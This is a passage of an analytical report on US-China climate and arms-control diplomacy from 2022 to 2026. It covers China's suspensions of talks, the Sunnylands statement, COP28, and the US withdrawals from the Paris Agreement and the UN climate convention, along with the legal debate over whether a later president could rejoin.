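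The leverage explanation therefore fits best, though it rests on inference by outsiders. It is less clear whether the leverage worked. US arms sales to Taiwan continued. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of travelling to Taipei, but the missiles China fired in August 2022 are at least as likely a reason as the lost climate talks. Shattuck thinks the tactic has mostly backfired, and points to Lithuania, which found other markets. He still expects Beijing to use it again, and considers talks on AI at great risk because the US administration wants them, as it did climate talks.

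### What stopped and what continued until COP27

The suspension stopped the working group from holding its first meeting. China also called off bilateral meetings planned for September on methane, forestry, clean energy and cities. Nobody outside the Chinese government knew what else the suspension covered. Alden Meyer of E3G, a climate think tank, could not tell whether it applied only to talks between Kerry and Xie or to research at every level, which he thought would be worse.

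Joint research seems to have suffered less than the official meetings, at least at first. In the South China Morning Post's *Suspension of China-US climate talks clouds prospects for joint research, academics say*, Teng Fei of Tsinghua University said that work on methane was unaffected so far but that tensions could affect unofficial contacts. Ma Jun, who runs an environmental institute in Beijing, expected government-affiliated institutes and universities to be affected more than independent groups. Yang Yang, a climate scientist in Nanjing, worried about losing chances to work with Americans, though he said working with US government institutes was already restricted.

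Teng also pointed out that the more important cooperation, on technology, had ended in 2020 along with the joint Clean Energy Research Center. So by 2022 Beijing had little cooperation left to suspend. Belinda Schäpe, also of E3G, wrote that the bilateral channels had made little progress since Glasgow.

This makes the damage hard to judge. The suspension did little harm to work already under way, but the loss of what the working group might have done could have been larger. Ma thought the envoys had been about to reach "a more substantive phase". Li Shuo said earlier exchanges had helped bring about the Paris Agreement and had played a part in China's decisions to aim for carbon neutrality and to stop building coal plants abroad. If he is right, the main harm from a break in talks is that it prevents new commitments, which the record cannot show.

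China did not extend the suspension to the UN negotiations or to its own targets. Hou's source said that China would keep taking part in the multilateral process and meeting its treaty duties, and it did. In the United States, Congress passed a large climate law within days of the suspension.

Kerry protested that suspending cooperation "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world". At the end of August he appealed to Xi to resume it, without visible effect, and called climate "the one area that should not be subject to interruption" in an interview quoted by The Business Standard.

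The two envoys kept up some private contact during the suspension, but their accounts of it differ. Xie told reporters at COP27 that unofficial exchanges had never stopped, while Kerry had described sending texts and e-mails that went unanswered. Air Freight News' *US, China meet for climate talks as Xie says door is open*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, gives both versions and Xie's count of eight e-mails between them during that time. Xie also said he was the one who restarted the private conversation. Both accounts can be true if Kerry wrote first, heard nothing for some time and then got a reply once Beijing was ready.

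Eight e-mails in about three months was little contact for teams that had once met 35 times in a year. At COP27 the envoys had at least three informal meetings, which Kerry insisted were not negotiations, according to a *New York Times* story summarised in SEJ's *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*. The largest dispute at the conference was over money for poor countries hit by climate disasters, yet several days into it Xie said that no American had raised with him whether China should contribute. Kerry and Xie's friendship kept the two sides in touch, but they did little official business until Biden and Xi met in Bali in mid-November and agreed to let formal talks resume, as AFP (2022) reported.

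### The nuclear consultations of 2023 and 2024

China and the United States held formal talks on nuclear arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023, the first in almost five years. The State Department said such talks were needed to "help avert an unconstrained arms race" and to keep competition from turning into conflict, VOA reported. The United States then proposed another round.

On 17 July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that China would "hold off" on further consultations, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). He blamed the United States entirely, but said China would stay in contact on arms control if Washington respected China's core interests.

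Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the sales that the US government had approved since the November meeting:

| Date | Package | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
| February 2024 | Military electronics and support | $75 million |
| 5 June 2024 | F-16 spare and repair parts | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Loitering munitions and drones | $360 million |

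Together they come to a little over $1 billion, though not every approval leads to a delivery. In April 2024 Congress also set aside $2 billion to finance Taiwanese arms purchases.

The sales alone do not explain the timing. The United States has sold arms to Taiwan for decades. In August 2023 the Biden administration told Congress that it would help pay for a transfer for the first time, using a programme normally reserved for sovereign states, and Chinese officials still came to Washington less than three months later.

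Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, explains the suspension more fully. The American side hoped to learn about China's nuclear plans at the November meeting, and a senior US official complained afterwards of hearing nothing new. The Chinese side wanted signs that the United States would give up "strategic competition", and saw none. Four months later, unofficial talks in Shanghai between experts from both countries also went badly. One long-standing Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart". The Chinese experts' views reached senior officials, and Kulacki thinks it highly likely that they influenced the decision.

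His account depends partly on inference, but it shows why a suspension may not be a punishment. A government that expects nothing from a set of talks can use a dispute over Taiwan as a respectable reason to stop them. Beijing seems to have wanted the climate talks in some form, since Xie kept writing to Kerry and came back at the first political opening, but there is much less sign that it wanted the nuclear talks. The United States was the more eager party in both cases. In the nuclear talks, it was asking for transparency about a growing Chinese arsenal, while China was not asking for anything Washington was prepared to give.

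More than two years after Lin's announcement, nuclear matters were under discussion again. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, Trump called for arms control negotiations with China and Russia (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). His administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (2026). In December, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that all three powers were to hold discussions.

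### Whether talks meant to prevent disaster have been exempt

The military channels cut in 2022 are a closer comparison for nuclear talks than climate is. They exist so that a collision at sea or a misread exercise does not become a war, and the risk of one was unusually high in the week when China cancelled them. Climate came back first, and the military channels took the longest:

| Channel | China's word, 5 August 2022 | Return | Months |
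| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate talks | Suspended | Formal talks resumed, November 2022 | 3 |
| Drug control | Suspended | Biden and Xi welcomed its resumption, November 2023 | 15 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | Biden and Xi welcomed their resumption, November 2023 | 15 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | Officials met, January 2024 | 17 |
| Theatre commanders | Cancelled | Commanders spoke, September 2024 | 25 |

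The length of the climate halt depends on what counts as resuming talks. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, dates the return of formal climate diplomacy to the summer of 2023, eleven months after the suspension. Even by that measure, climate was the first of the five suspended areas of cooperation to resume.

So the seriousness of a subject did not protect talks about it in 2022, and may have made them a more attractive target. American officials wanted the military talks because they feared an accident, and when one side is afraid to lose a channel, the other can gain leverage by threatening to close it. When China stopped the nuclear consultations in 2024, the State Department replied that linking them to arms sales "undermines strategic stability". Kerry had made the same argument about the climate talks, and it had no more effect this time.

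Beijing was more selective in 2024, stopping the nuclear consultations because of Taiwan but leaving the restored military channels open. Two months later, defence officials held another round of talks, and the theatre commanders spoke for the first time since the 2022 break. According to Shattuck, the military talks have continued under the second Trump administration. China may have kept these channels open in 2024 because it had come to value them for its own safety, or because closing them would have broken an agreement Xi had personally made at a summit eight months before the nuclear talks stopped.

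China had taken a similar step before. After American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, it postponed consultations on arms control and non-proliferation, as well as military exchanges.

Shattuck recommends the Cold War as a better model because Washington and Moscow learned to keep arms control apart from their other disputes, but they did so inconsistently. Lyndon Johnson called off the opening of strategic arms talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Richard Nixon deliberately linked negotiations to other disputes and threatened to cancel a summit to make the Soviet Union restrain North Vietnam. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, disagreed with him and argued that each negotiation was independent of the others. In 1980, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set aside a signed arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Shattuck's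 best-known example of separation is Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles alone, which separated one weapons issue from a larger weapons package but did not shield arms control from a dispute about something else.

A better example is the Moscow summit of May 1972. Two weeks beforehand, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, and many of his advisers expected the Soviet leaders to cancel. They went ahead, and the two sides signed their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons. Leonid Brezhnev had as much reason to be offended as Xi did in 2022, but he wanted the agreements for his own country and stood to lose them if he cancelled.

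## The return to talks and the Sunnylands statement, 2022 to 2025

China's suspension of the climate talks in August 2022 had no end date, and the two climate envoys could not lift it themselves. Kerry said in October 2022 that any return to formal talks had to come from Biden and Xi (Schonhardt, 2022, *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks*). The talks resumed in stages over the next fifteen months, and most stages required someone more senior than the envoys to act first.

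### From Bali to Beijing

Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022, their first meeting in person since Biden took office. They agreed to "empower key senior officials" to stay in contact and work on a list of subjects that included climate, debt relief, health and food, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022). They also agreed that Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, would visit China. The readout doesn't mention the suspension or the climate working group, but it was enough. The two climate teams, both at COP27 in Egypt that week, could talk formally again, and Kerry and Xie held a video meeting in January 2023, as Sim reported in *Could US climate envoy John Kerry be ‘channel for communications’ with China?*

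On 3 February, Blinken postponed his trip a few hours before he was due to leave, because a Chinese balloon was flying over the United States (DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023)). The United States shot down what it called a spy balloon, though China said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. Neither government suspended the climate talks this time, but the talks made no visible progress for the next two months. This may also have been because Xie had suffered what Kerry called "something of a stroke" in January, which kept him from working for about six weeks, according to Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks*.

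China also kept the climate channel open after McCarthy met Taiwan's president in early April. Later that month Xie invited Kerry to China. Kerry told Reuters that Biden had authorised the trip, but that China first had to publish its plan for cutting methane, which was several months overdue, and make progress in moving away from coal (Ratz, Marsh and Volcovici (2023), in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry says China has invited him for talks*). China had still not published the plan when Kerry landed in Beijing in July, so the US evidently considered holding the meeting more important than enforcing that condition.

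In 2023 Kerry went to Beijing after Blinken, who went in June, and Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, who went in early July. Analysts whom Sim quoted in May had thought that a visit by Kerry could be the first step towards a wider thaw. The order of the visits doesn't fit the common description of climate as the subject the two governments can talk about when they can't talk about anything else.

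### Kerry's visit and Xi's speech

Kerry visited Beijing from 16 to 19 July 2023, his third trip there as envoy and his first since September 2021 (The Diplomat, *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way*, 2023). He left without a joint statement, a commitment to resume the working group, or any progress on methane or coal (Bland, *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*). Kerry said he had come to "unstick" the talks, and by that modest standard he succeeded, since the two sides planned further rounds (Axios, *U.S.-China climate talks are back on track*, 2023).

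Wang Yi, now the Communist Party's most senior foreign policy official, again told Kerry that climate cooperation depended on the general state of relations. China Daily's *Senior Chinese diplomat meets US special presidential envoy for climate* reports that he also hoped Washington would "properly handle the Taiwan question". Kerry maintained that climate was a "free-standing" problem, and neither government had changed its position since 2021.

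Xi did not meet Kerry, but spoke at a national conference on environmental protection on 17 and 18 July, while Kerry was in Beijing. Xi called China's commitments to peak its emissions and reach carbon neutrality "unswerving", but said that the path, pace and intensity "should and must be determined by the country itself" (Xinhua's *Xi stresses building Beautiful China, advancing modernization featuring human-nature harmony* (2023)). The *People's Daily* put the speech on its front page. Kerry replied that the United States was not dictating anything to anybody, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* (2023).

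*Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the content as China's consistent position and probably a response to Kerry's calls for bolder targets. But the timing made it harder for any Chinese official to sign something that looked like a concession to a visitor. SIPRI likewise finds that Chinese leaders don't want to appear to set climate policy under American pressure.

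If Xi meant what he said, talks with Washington could add little to China's targets beyond what Beijing was already willing to do.

### How a text became possible

The two governments spent the autumn preparing for a meeting between Biden and Xi. In October Wang Yi went to Washington, where he met Biden and held two days of talks with Blinken and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. UPI (2023) reported that many observers saw the visit as preparation for the summit. In early November China published its methane plan, about a year late. Li Shuo, by then at the Asia Society Policy Institute, said that without the plan there "certainly wouldn't have been further deals", quoted in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 16 November 2023* (2023).

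Kerry and Xie then negotiated at Sunnylands from 4 to 7 November. Their governments held the result back until 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco.

At that summit the presidents welcomed the envoys' work and the return of military and anti-drug cooperation, and endorsed government talks on AI risks, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the climate statement among the same results. So the climate statement was part of a package to stabilise the relationship.

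It is hard to prove that Beijing would have refused a climate text without a summit, but the July visit comes fairly close to a test. The same two envoys discussed much the same agenda for four days, with no summit imminent, and produced nothing in writing. The missing methane plan may explain some of the difference.

### What the statement contained

The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) has 25 points, many of which reaffirm earlier commitments or restart earlier work.

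| Subject | What the two governments agreed | New or restated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working group | Start it, to cover energy, methane, reuse of materials, local climate action and deforestation | Restated from Glasgow, 2021 |
| Renewable energy | Support efforts to triple world capacity by 2030; speed up building at home | Global goal restated from the G20, September 2023 |
| Power stations | Expect "meaningful absolute" emission cuts after the peak, in the 2020s | New for China |
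| 2035 targets | Cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases | New for China |
| Methane | Start technical cooperation at once; put methane actions or targets into the 2035 targets | Builds on Glasgow; the 2035 link is new |
| Carbon capture | Aim for at least five large cooperative projects in each country by 2030 | New |
| Energy Efficiency Forum | Restart it | Restored |
| Coal | No end date and no phase-down | Less than Glasgow |

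The pledge on 2035 targets was the most important of the new points. China is the world's largest emitter of methane, but its earlier targets had not included gases other than CO2. Carbon Brief gives two estimates of China's methane emissions, equivalent to 1.7 and 1.9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The pledge settled which gases China's next target would cover, but not how large the cuts would be. Both countries also promised targets in line with the Paris temperature goal, but they did not agree on how to check this.

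Li counts the sentence on power stations as the other notable advance, because China had never before openly discussed what would happen to its emissions after they peaked (*Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*). The commitment is weak, however, because the two governments only "anticipate" the cuts, and a *Politico* reporter noticed that the Chinese version does not tie them to the 2020s. Nate Hultman, a former State Department official, pointed out that China could stop building renewables and still meet its existing targets, but he took the sentence as a sign that China did not intend to stop (Scientific American's *What the U.S.-China Agreement Means for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*).

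The five carbon capture projects are the only numerical domestic goal that either government set. Both supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity, but neither promised to triple its own.

The Sunnylands statement mentions coal only as one of the fuels that renewable power should replace and in a list of topics for COP28. It reaffirms the Glasgow declaration as a whole but does not repeat China's promise in that declaration to phase down coal use. Bernice Lee of Chatham House thought the two sides had probably found it too difficult to agree on wording about fossil fuels.

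Neither side had much room to commit to cutting fossil fuels. US oil production was setting records. China had promised in 2021 to "strictly control" coal power but had since added more than 44 gigawatts of it, double what the United States retired in the same period, according to Scientific American. A few days before the Sunnylands statement came out, China's planning agency announced that it would start paying coal plants in January 2024 to keep capacity available.

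Opinions of the statement differed. Hultman, Cui and colleagues, in *The new U.S.-China climate statement*, found "substantial new areas of commitment", especially on all greenhouse gases. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* called it welcome progress and a possible return to treating climate as a bright spot in a bad relationship. Li found "no groundbreaking domestic commitment" of the kind Obama and Xi had made, and said the statement's purpose was to resume dialogues after the suspension and the balloon incident.

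Li's description fits most of the 25 points, but the pledge to cover all greenhouse gases was more than repair. China kept that pledge in September 2025, eight months after the bilateral talks had stopped, when Xi announced a 2035 target of cutting net greenhouse gas emissions across the economy to 7–10% below their peak. Many outside analysts thought the cut too small for the Paris temperature goal. China might have covered all gases even without the bilateral pledge, since the COP28 decision encouraged every country to do so.

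### What it changed at COP28

COP28 opened in Dubai about two weeks after the summit. Nearly every government there agreed to "transition away from fossil fuels", the first such agreement in 28 years of UN climate negotiations, though Carbon Brief's *COP28* reports that it contained a "litany of loopholes". Kerry and Xie both said their cooperation deserved some of the credit.

The evidence is better for renewables than for fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 14 December 2023* (2023) finds that key language from Sunnylands went into the conference's main decision, the global stocktake, which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement. That decision includes the goal of tripling renewable capacity. But Germany had already proposed this goal for COP28 in the spring, and the G20 leaders had backed it in September. Support from the two largest emitters made it easier to adopt, but it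 probably had a good chance anyway.

The Sunnylands statement contains nothing on the long-term future of fossil fuels, which was the main dispute in Dubai (Li (2023), in *Three Observations on China at COP28*). The case that the two countries helped secure agreement on this issue therefore depends on what their delegations did at the conference. Xie said that when the negotiations were stuck, China and the United States offered "joint proposals" that helped to break the deadlock (Xu (2023), in *Sino-US cooperation ends COP28 deadlock*). S&P Global reported that observers credited China with using its good relations with some oil-exporting countries to bring them closer to the developed ones. That is plausible, and it suggests that working contact between the envoys mattered more than their written statement. But Xie was describing his own success, and nobody can know what the conference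 would have agreed without him.

At the same conference, China also declined to sign a voluntary pledge to triple renewable capacity and double the rate of energy efficiency gains, although it did not block the same goals in the formal decision. According to Li, Beijing declined because it distrusts side declarations, doubted that it could meet the efficiency goal, and would not accept a late addition about coal. The two countries and the United Arab Emirates hosted the promised methane summit on 2 December, but it produced no concrete targets for cutting methane.

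### The working group under new envoys

The working group first met by video on 12 January 2024, 26 months after the Glasgow declaration and 17 months after China suspended climate talks. By that measure, climate talks took as long to resume as the defence policy talks that China had cancelled on the same day in 2022. The subgroup leaders were deputy ministers and agency officials from both sides, including David Turk of the US Department of Energy and Zhao Chenxin of China's planning agency, according to China Daily's *New envoy named as China, US launch climate action group* (2024). With other ministries involved, the channel no longer depended only on the two envoys, as it had in 2022.

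Both countries named new climate envoys in January 2024. Xie stepped down for health reasons, and China replaced him with Liu Zhenmin, a former vice foreign minister and UN official. Later that month, the White House announced that John Podesta would succeed Kerry.

Some people close to the talks had feared what would happen when Xie and Kerry left. In spring 2023, when Xie was ill and Kerry was talking about retirement, the former climate diplomat Thom Woodroofe asked, "If not them now, then who?" Kerry later said in Dubai that his friendship with Xie was the reason the two countries could work together there, in Paris and in Glasgow.

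The friendship between Kerry and Xie seems to have helped them agree on a detailed text quickly once the presidents wanted one. Each knew which wording the other could get accepted at home, and in 2023 they finished in four days at Sunnylands what they had failed to finish in July. But their friendship had not prevented or ended the suspension, and the channel may have lost weeks of work because of Xie's illness.

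Podesta and Liu kept the meetings going. They first met in person in Washington on 8 and 9 May. China Daily (2024) reported that the vice-chairman of China's expert panel on climate called the meeting a sign of "sustained momentum". Liu was already familiar to the Americans, as he had been seen several times at COP28 with Susan Biniaz, a veteran US negotiator. A conference on local climate action followed in Berkeley at the end of May, within the deadline set at Sunnylands.

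The results were mostly exchanges of information. In May the two sides agreed to share more technical and policy experience, help officials and companies use equipment that cuts methane, and improve how they measure emissions, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. The readout also refers back to China's coal phase-down, which the Sunnylands text left out.

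The group met in Beijing from 4 to 6 September. By then it had four subgroups, on energy, methane, reuse of materials and local action (press release carried by Publicnow, 2024). There was none on deforestation, the fifth subject named at Sunnylands. The envoys discussed their countries' 2035 targets and agreed to host another methane summit at COP29. The two countries and Azerbaijan hosted it in Baku on 12 November, a week after Trump won the US presidential election (Climate and Clean Air Coalition, *The Sprint to Cut Climate Super Pollutants*, 2024).

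Methane is an example of how slowly such work produces results. The most concrete goal in China's methane plan is to capture and use 6 billion cubic metres of coal-mine methane a year by 2030, which one analyst put at about 10% of the coal sector's methane. The plan contains 20 tasks but no figure for total methane cuts, partly because China measures its emissions poorly, so better measurement was a sensible place for the two countries to start. But American methods for cutting methane would only partly work in China. As Teng Fei of Tsinghua University pointed out, American methane comes mainly from oil and gas, while China's comes mainly from coal mines, where cutting it is harder and costs more.

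The change of envoys did not stop the talks, and Wang and Bland credit the working group for keeping the two sides in regular contact. We don't know whether Podesta and Liu could have negotiated another agreement like the Sunnylands statement. They had one year, much of it with a US election approaching, and new national targets were not due until 2025.

Much remained unfinished at the end of 2024. The United States had filed its 2035 target in December, pledging to cut emissions 61–66% below 2005 levels, but China had not yet announced its own. Neither of the 2024 readouts mentions the ten carbon capture projects, and the methane subgroup had no numerical target. In January 2025, a year after the working group first met, the new administration in Washington let the channel lapse.

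## The second US withdrawal and the exit from the climate convention, 2025 and 2026

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the United States notified the UN a week later. After announcing the first withdrawal in 2017, he had to wait 29 months before the treaty allowed him to give notice. The three-year bar on giving notice restarted when the United States rejoined in February 2021, but it had expired in February 2024, so this time the country could leave a year after giving notice.

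How much the bar on giving notice of withdrawal restrains the next president depends on when in a president's term the country joins. Obama joined near the end of his presidency, so nearly all of the bar fell in his successor's term. Biden rejoined on his first day, and the bar expired while he was still president. If a future president also rejoins soon after taking office, a successor who disagrees will be able to give notice at once and leave a year later.

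| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders the withdrawal from the Paris Agreement |
| 27 January 2025 | The United States notifies the UN |
| 4 February 2025 | Trump orders a review of all international agreements and organisations |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the climate convention |
| 27 January 2026 | The Paris withdrawal takes effect |
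| 27 February 2026 | The United States notifies the UN that it is leaving the convention |
| 27 February 2027 | The withdrawal from the convention takes effect |

The UN notification *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) gives the dates of notice and exit for the Paris Agreement, and *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) gives them for the convention. In December 2026 the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but remains a party to the convention for a few more weeks.

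In January 2025 Trump announced that the country would leave "any agreement, pact, accord, or similar commitment" made under the convention. The notice that followed was narrower, as *U.S. Submits Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (Markowitz, Cassady and Chapman, 2025) points out, and did not include the convention itself. The memorandum of January 2026 went much further. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (Westrate, 2026) counts 31 UN bodies and 35 others on its list, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

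For seven weeks it was unclear whether Trump meant to leave the convention formally, because his memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, which a country can do while remaining a party. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February.

### Why this goes deeper than 2017

During Trump's first term, the United States stayed in the climate convention and kept taking part in its meetings. Sue Biniaz, the lead US climate lawyer for nearly three decades, calls this a compromise in an interview published as Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026). As she understood it, some officials in 2017 wanted to stay in the Paris Agreement with a different target, while others wanted to leave both the agreement and the convention. She doubts that anyone in the second administration argued for staying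 in either.

Biniaz also says she heard second-hand that some people wanted to leave the convention because they disliked how quickly Biden had rejoined the Paris Agreement. Only a party to the convention can join that agreement, so a future president who wanted to return would first have to rejoin the convention.

She and her interviewer, Jody Freeman of Harvard Law School, also thought opposition at home was much quieter than in 2017, when companies had publicly urged Trump to stay in. By contrast, China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, called the reaction in American society "much more intense" this time in NewsChina's *Partners in Action (II)*. Liu had reason to encourage Americans he hoped to keep working with, and Biniaz and Freeman were probably better placed to judge what American companies were doing.

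In practice, the United States had stopped taking part well before it gave notice. In 2025 it skipped the mid-year climate talks in Bonn for the first time in three decades, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), and it sent no official delegation to COP30 in November. It also failed to file the yearly emissions report that the convention requires. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists the money that went too:

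- The United States normally pays about 22% of the UN climate secretariat's core budget. It stopped, and Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the gap.
- It cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund and then announced that it would leave the fund and give up its seat on the board.
- It made no contribution to the IPCC in 2025, after providing around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

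The IPCC has no exit procedure, so a government leaves by ceasing to take part. US officials missed its session in Hangzhou in March 2025, the first they had missed since its founding in 1988. But 55 researchers at US institutions are helping to write its next set of reports, because others nominated them after the government declined to. American universities are raising money for their travel.

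Paul Watkinson, a French climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that formal exit would not change what the United States was likely to do. That was a fair description of 2026, but the exit matters more for what happens after Trump leaves office.

Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected about 0.1°C more warming than it had a year earlier, assuming all countries keep their promises, and gave the formal US withdrawal as one reason. Because the projection counts promises, some of the increase comes from removing a US target that Trump had already abandoned a year before.

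### Whether a later president could return

Returning is easy under international law. A country becomes a party to the convention 90 days after it deposits its instrument with the UN, and joining the Paris Agreement takes another 30 days. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, calculate that a president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to both within 120 days. By then the country would have been outside the Paris Agreement for more than three years, compared with 107 days after the first withdrawal.

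US law is less clear, because the convention went through the Senate. Senators approved it without opposition in 1992, but finding 67 votes for a climate treaty today would be very hard. In Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, Biniaz and Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that a future president could rejoin without a new vote because the Senate's 1992 resolution is still in effect. Biniaz suggested the idea in a short paper in 2017, and Galbraith developed it in a law review article three years later.

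Their argument depends on the fact that when the Senate approves a treaty, it permits the president to join but can't make him do so. Biniaz sees no reason why that permission should disappear because one president joined and another left. She accepts that the case would be weaker if the treaty had changed materially in the meantime, but the convention has not. Nevitt and Patel add that the Senate's resolution has no time limit and does not require unbroken membership.

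Presidents have rejoined international organisations in a similar way. The United States joined the International Labour Organization in 1934, left in the 1970s under Gerald Ford's policy and returned under Carter in 1980 without going back to Congress. It has also left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, more than once. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School cites both examples and sees a "very strong case" for rejoining the convention without another vote. But presidents joined those two organisations under ordinary statutes, which stay in force until Congress repeals them. A Senate resolution isn't a statute, and Biniaz's argument holds only if the resolution stays in force in the same way.

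The Open Skies Treaty could have been a closer test of whether a president can rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote. The Senate approved the treaty, an agreement on observation flights, in 1993, and Trump left it in 2020. Galbraith argued in Lawfare that Biden could rejoin based on the original vote. Biden did not try, so no court has considered the theory, as Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School points out.

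Others think the Senate would have to vote again. According to Scientific American, some legal experts believe its consent does not last forever. DT Vollmer, a lawyer quoted in House Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition's *The US Will Stand Alone Outside the World’s Climate Treaty* (2026), thinks rejoining may be extremely difficult without a two-thirds majority. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, sees "no way back now" for the United States, though she calls this her own interpretation.

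The courts may never decide whether a president can rejoin the convention on the basis of the 1992 vote. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether Carter could end the defence treaty with Taiwan alone, and in 2002 a federal court declined to rule on George W. Bush's exit from a missile treaty with Russia. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving a treaty should require the same approval as joining it, which would make Trump's exit unlawful. But judges who won't review a president's exit from a treaty would probably not review a return either, so a president who relied on the 1992 vote would be likely to succeed in practice.

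Congress could change this by barring withdrawal from the climate convention without its approval, as it has already done for NATO, or by cancelling the Senate's 1992 consent. Neither looks likely in a divided Congress. Congress could also authorise a return by ordinary law, which would need majorities in both houses but not two-thirds of the Senate.

Westrate argues that without American negotiators present, other countries may agree on rules that even a willing US president could not accept without Congress. Obama could join the Paris Agreement on his own because American negotiators had kept out of the text anything that required a new law.

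*U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who went to COP31 with a House delegation, called her party's gains in the November 2026 midterm elections a chance to start preparing for a return. She acknowledged the damage to other countries' trust. If Biniaz and Galbraith are right, the president who takes office in 2029 can rejoin without the Senate, but the next one can leave again on a year's notice. Chinese negotiators had already cited the first withdrawal when they questioned American promises, and an easy return would give them little reason to stop.

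### What became of the talks with China

Trump did not have to follow a treaty procedure to end the climate talks with China. The working group had last met in September 2024, and neither government seems to have announced that it was over. China had not suspended anything this time, and Liu said China was "always open" to working with the United States on climate.

The United States soon dismantled its side of the channel. On 22 April 2025 the State Department said it had eliminated the climate envoy's office. Two days later it told the staff of the Office of Global Change, which handled US climate negotiations, that their office would close as well. A spokesperson called the office "unnecessary" and accused it of supporting efforts "to hobble the United States" through climate agreements (Schonhardt, *Rubio eliminates office that oversees climate talks*, 2025). Its staff had also represented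 the United States at the UN agencies for aviation and shipping (Baird Maritime, *US State Department guts activist-captured climate office, revamps energy bureau*). In July the department announced about 1,300 job cuts, which affected dozens of officials working on international climate issues (Schonhardt, *Trump team to cut 1,300 jobs from State Department*, 2025).

Career negotiators had stayed on through Trump's first term, and Biden could send Kerry to Shanghai within three months of taking office. A new president in 2029 would first have to hire people, and some of the experience would be hard to replace. Biniaz, for example, had worked on these negotiations from 1989 to 2017 and again from 2021.

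China kept its climate envoy, Liu. He accepted in 2025 that cooperation between the governments would "definitely be affected", but said work could continue through universities, local governments and non-governmental organisations, and that cooperation with California was going well. These were much the same substitutes as in 2017, and they still could not set a national target. In November 2025 Kerry, by then out of office, urged Washington to "sit down with China" (Zhao, 2025, *Direct dialogue on climate change stressed*), but the administration had hardly anyone left to send to such talks.

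### From absence to opposition

Trump's second administration also began to oppose climate measures by other governments. In 2025 many countries supported a plan at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to put a price on ships' emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and negotiators with the loss of visa rights. The member states then postponed the plan, which Biniaz attributes to American pressure. Schonhardt (2026), in *So long, Paris*, lists the tariff threats among the steps that isolated the United States on climate. The shipping agency isn't among the 66 bodies that Trump ordered the country to leave.

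Luke Kemp argued in 2017 that an unwilling United States would do less harm outside the Paris Agreement than inside it. In 2026, Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, similarly expected UN negotiations to go better without Trump's officials. Westrate found it strange that the administration would give up its chance to resist a phase-out of fossil fuels from within. The shipping case suggests that both points need some qualification, because a country with a market as large as the American one can put pressure on others by threatening their trade, whether or not it has a vote on the treaty in question.

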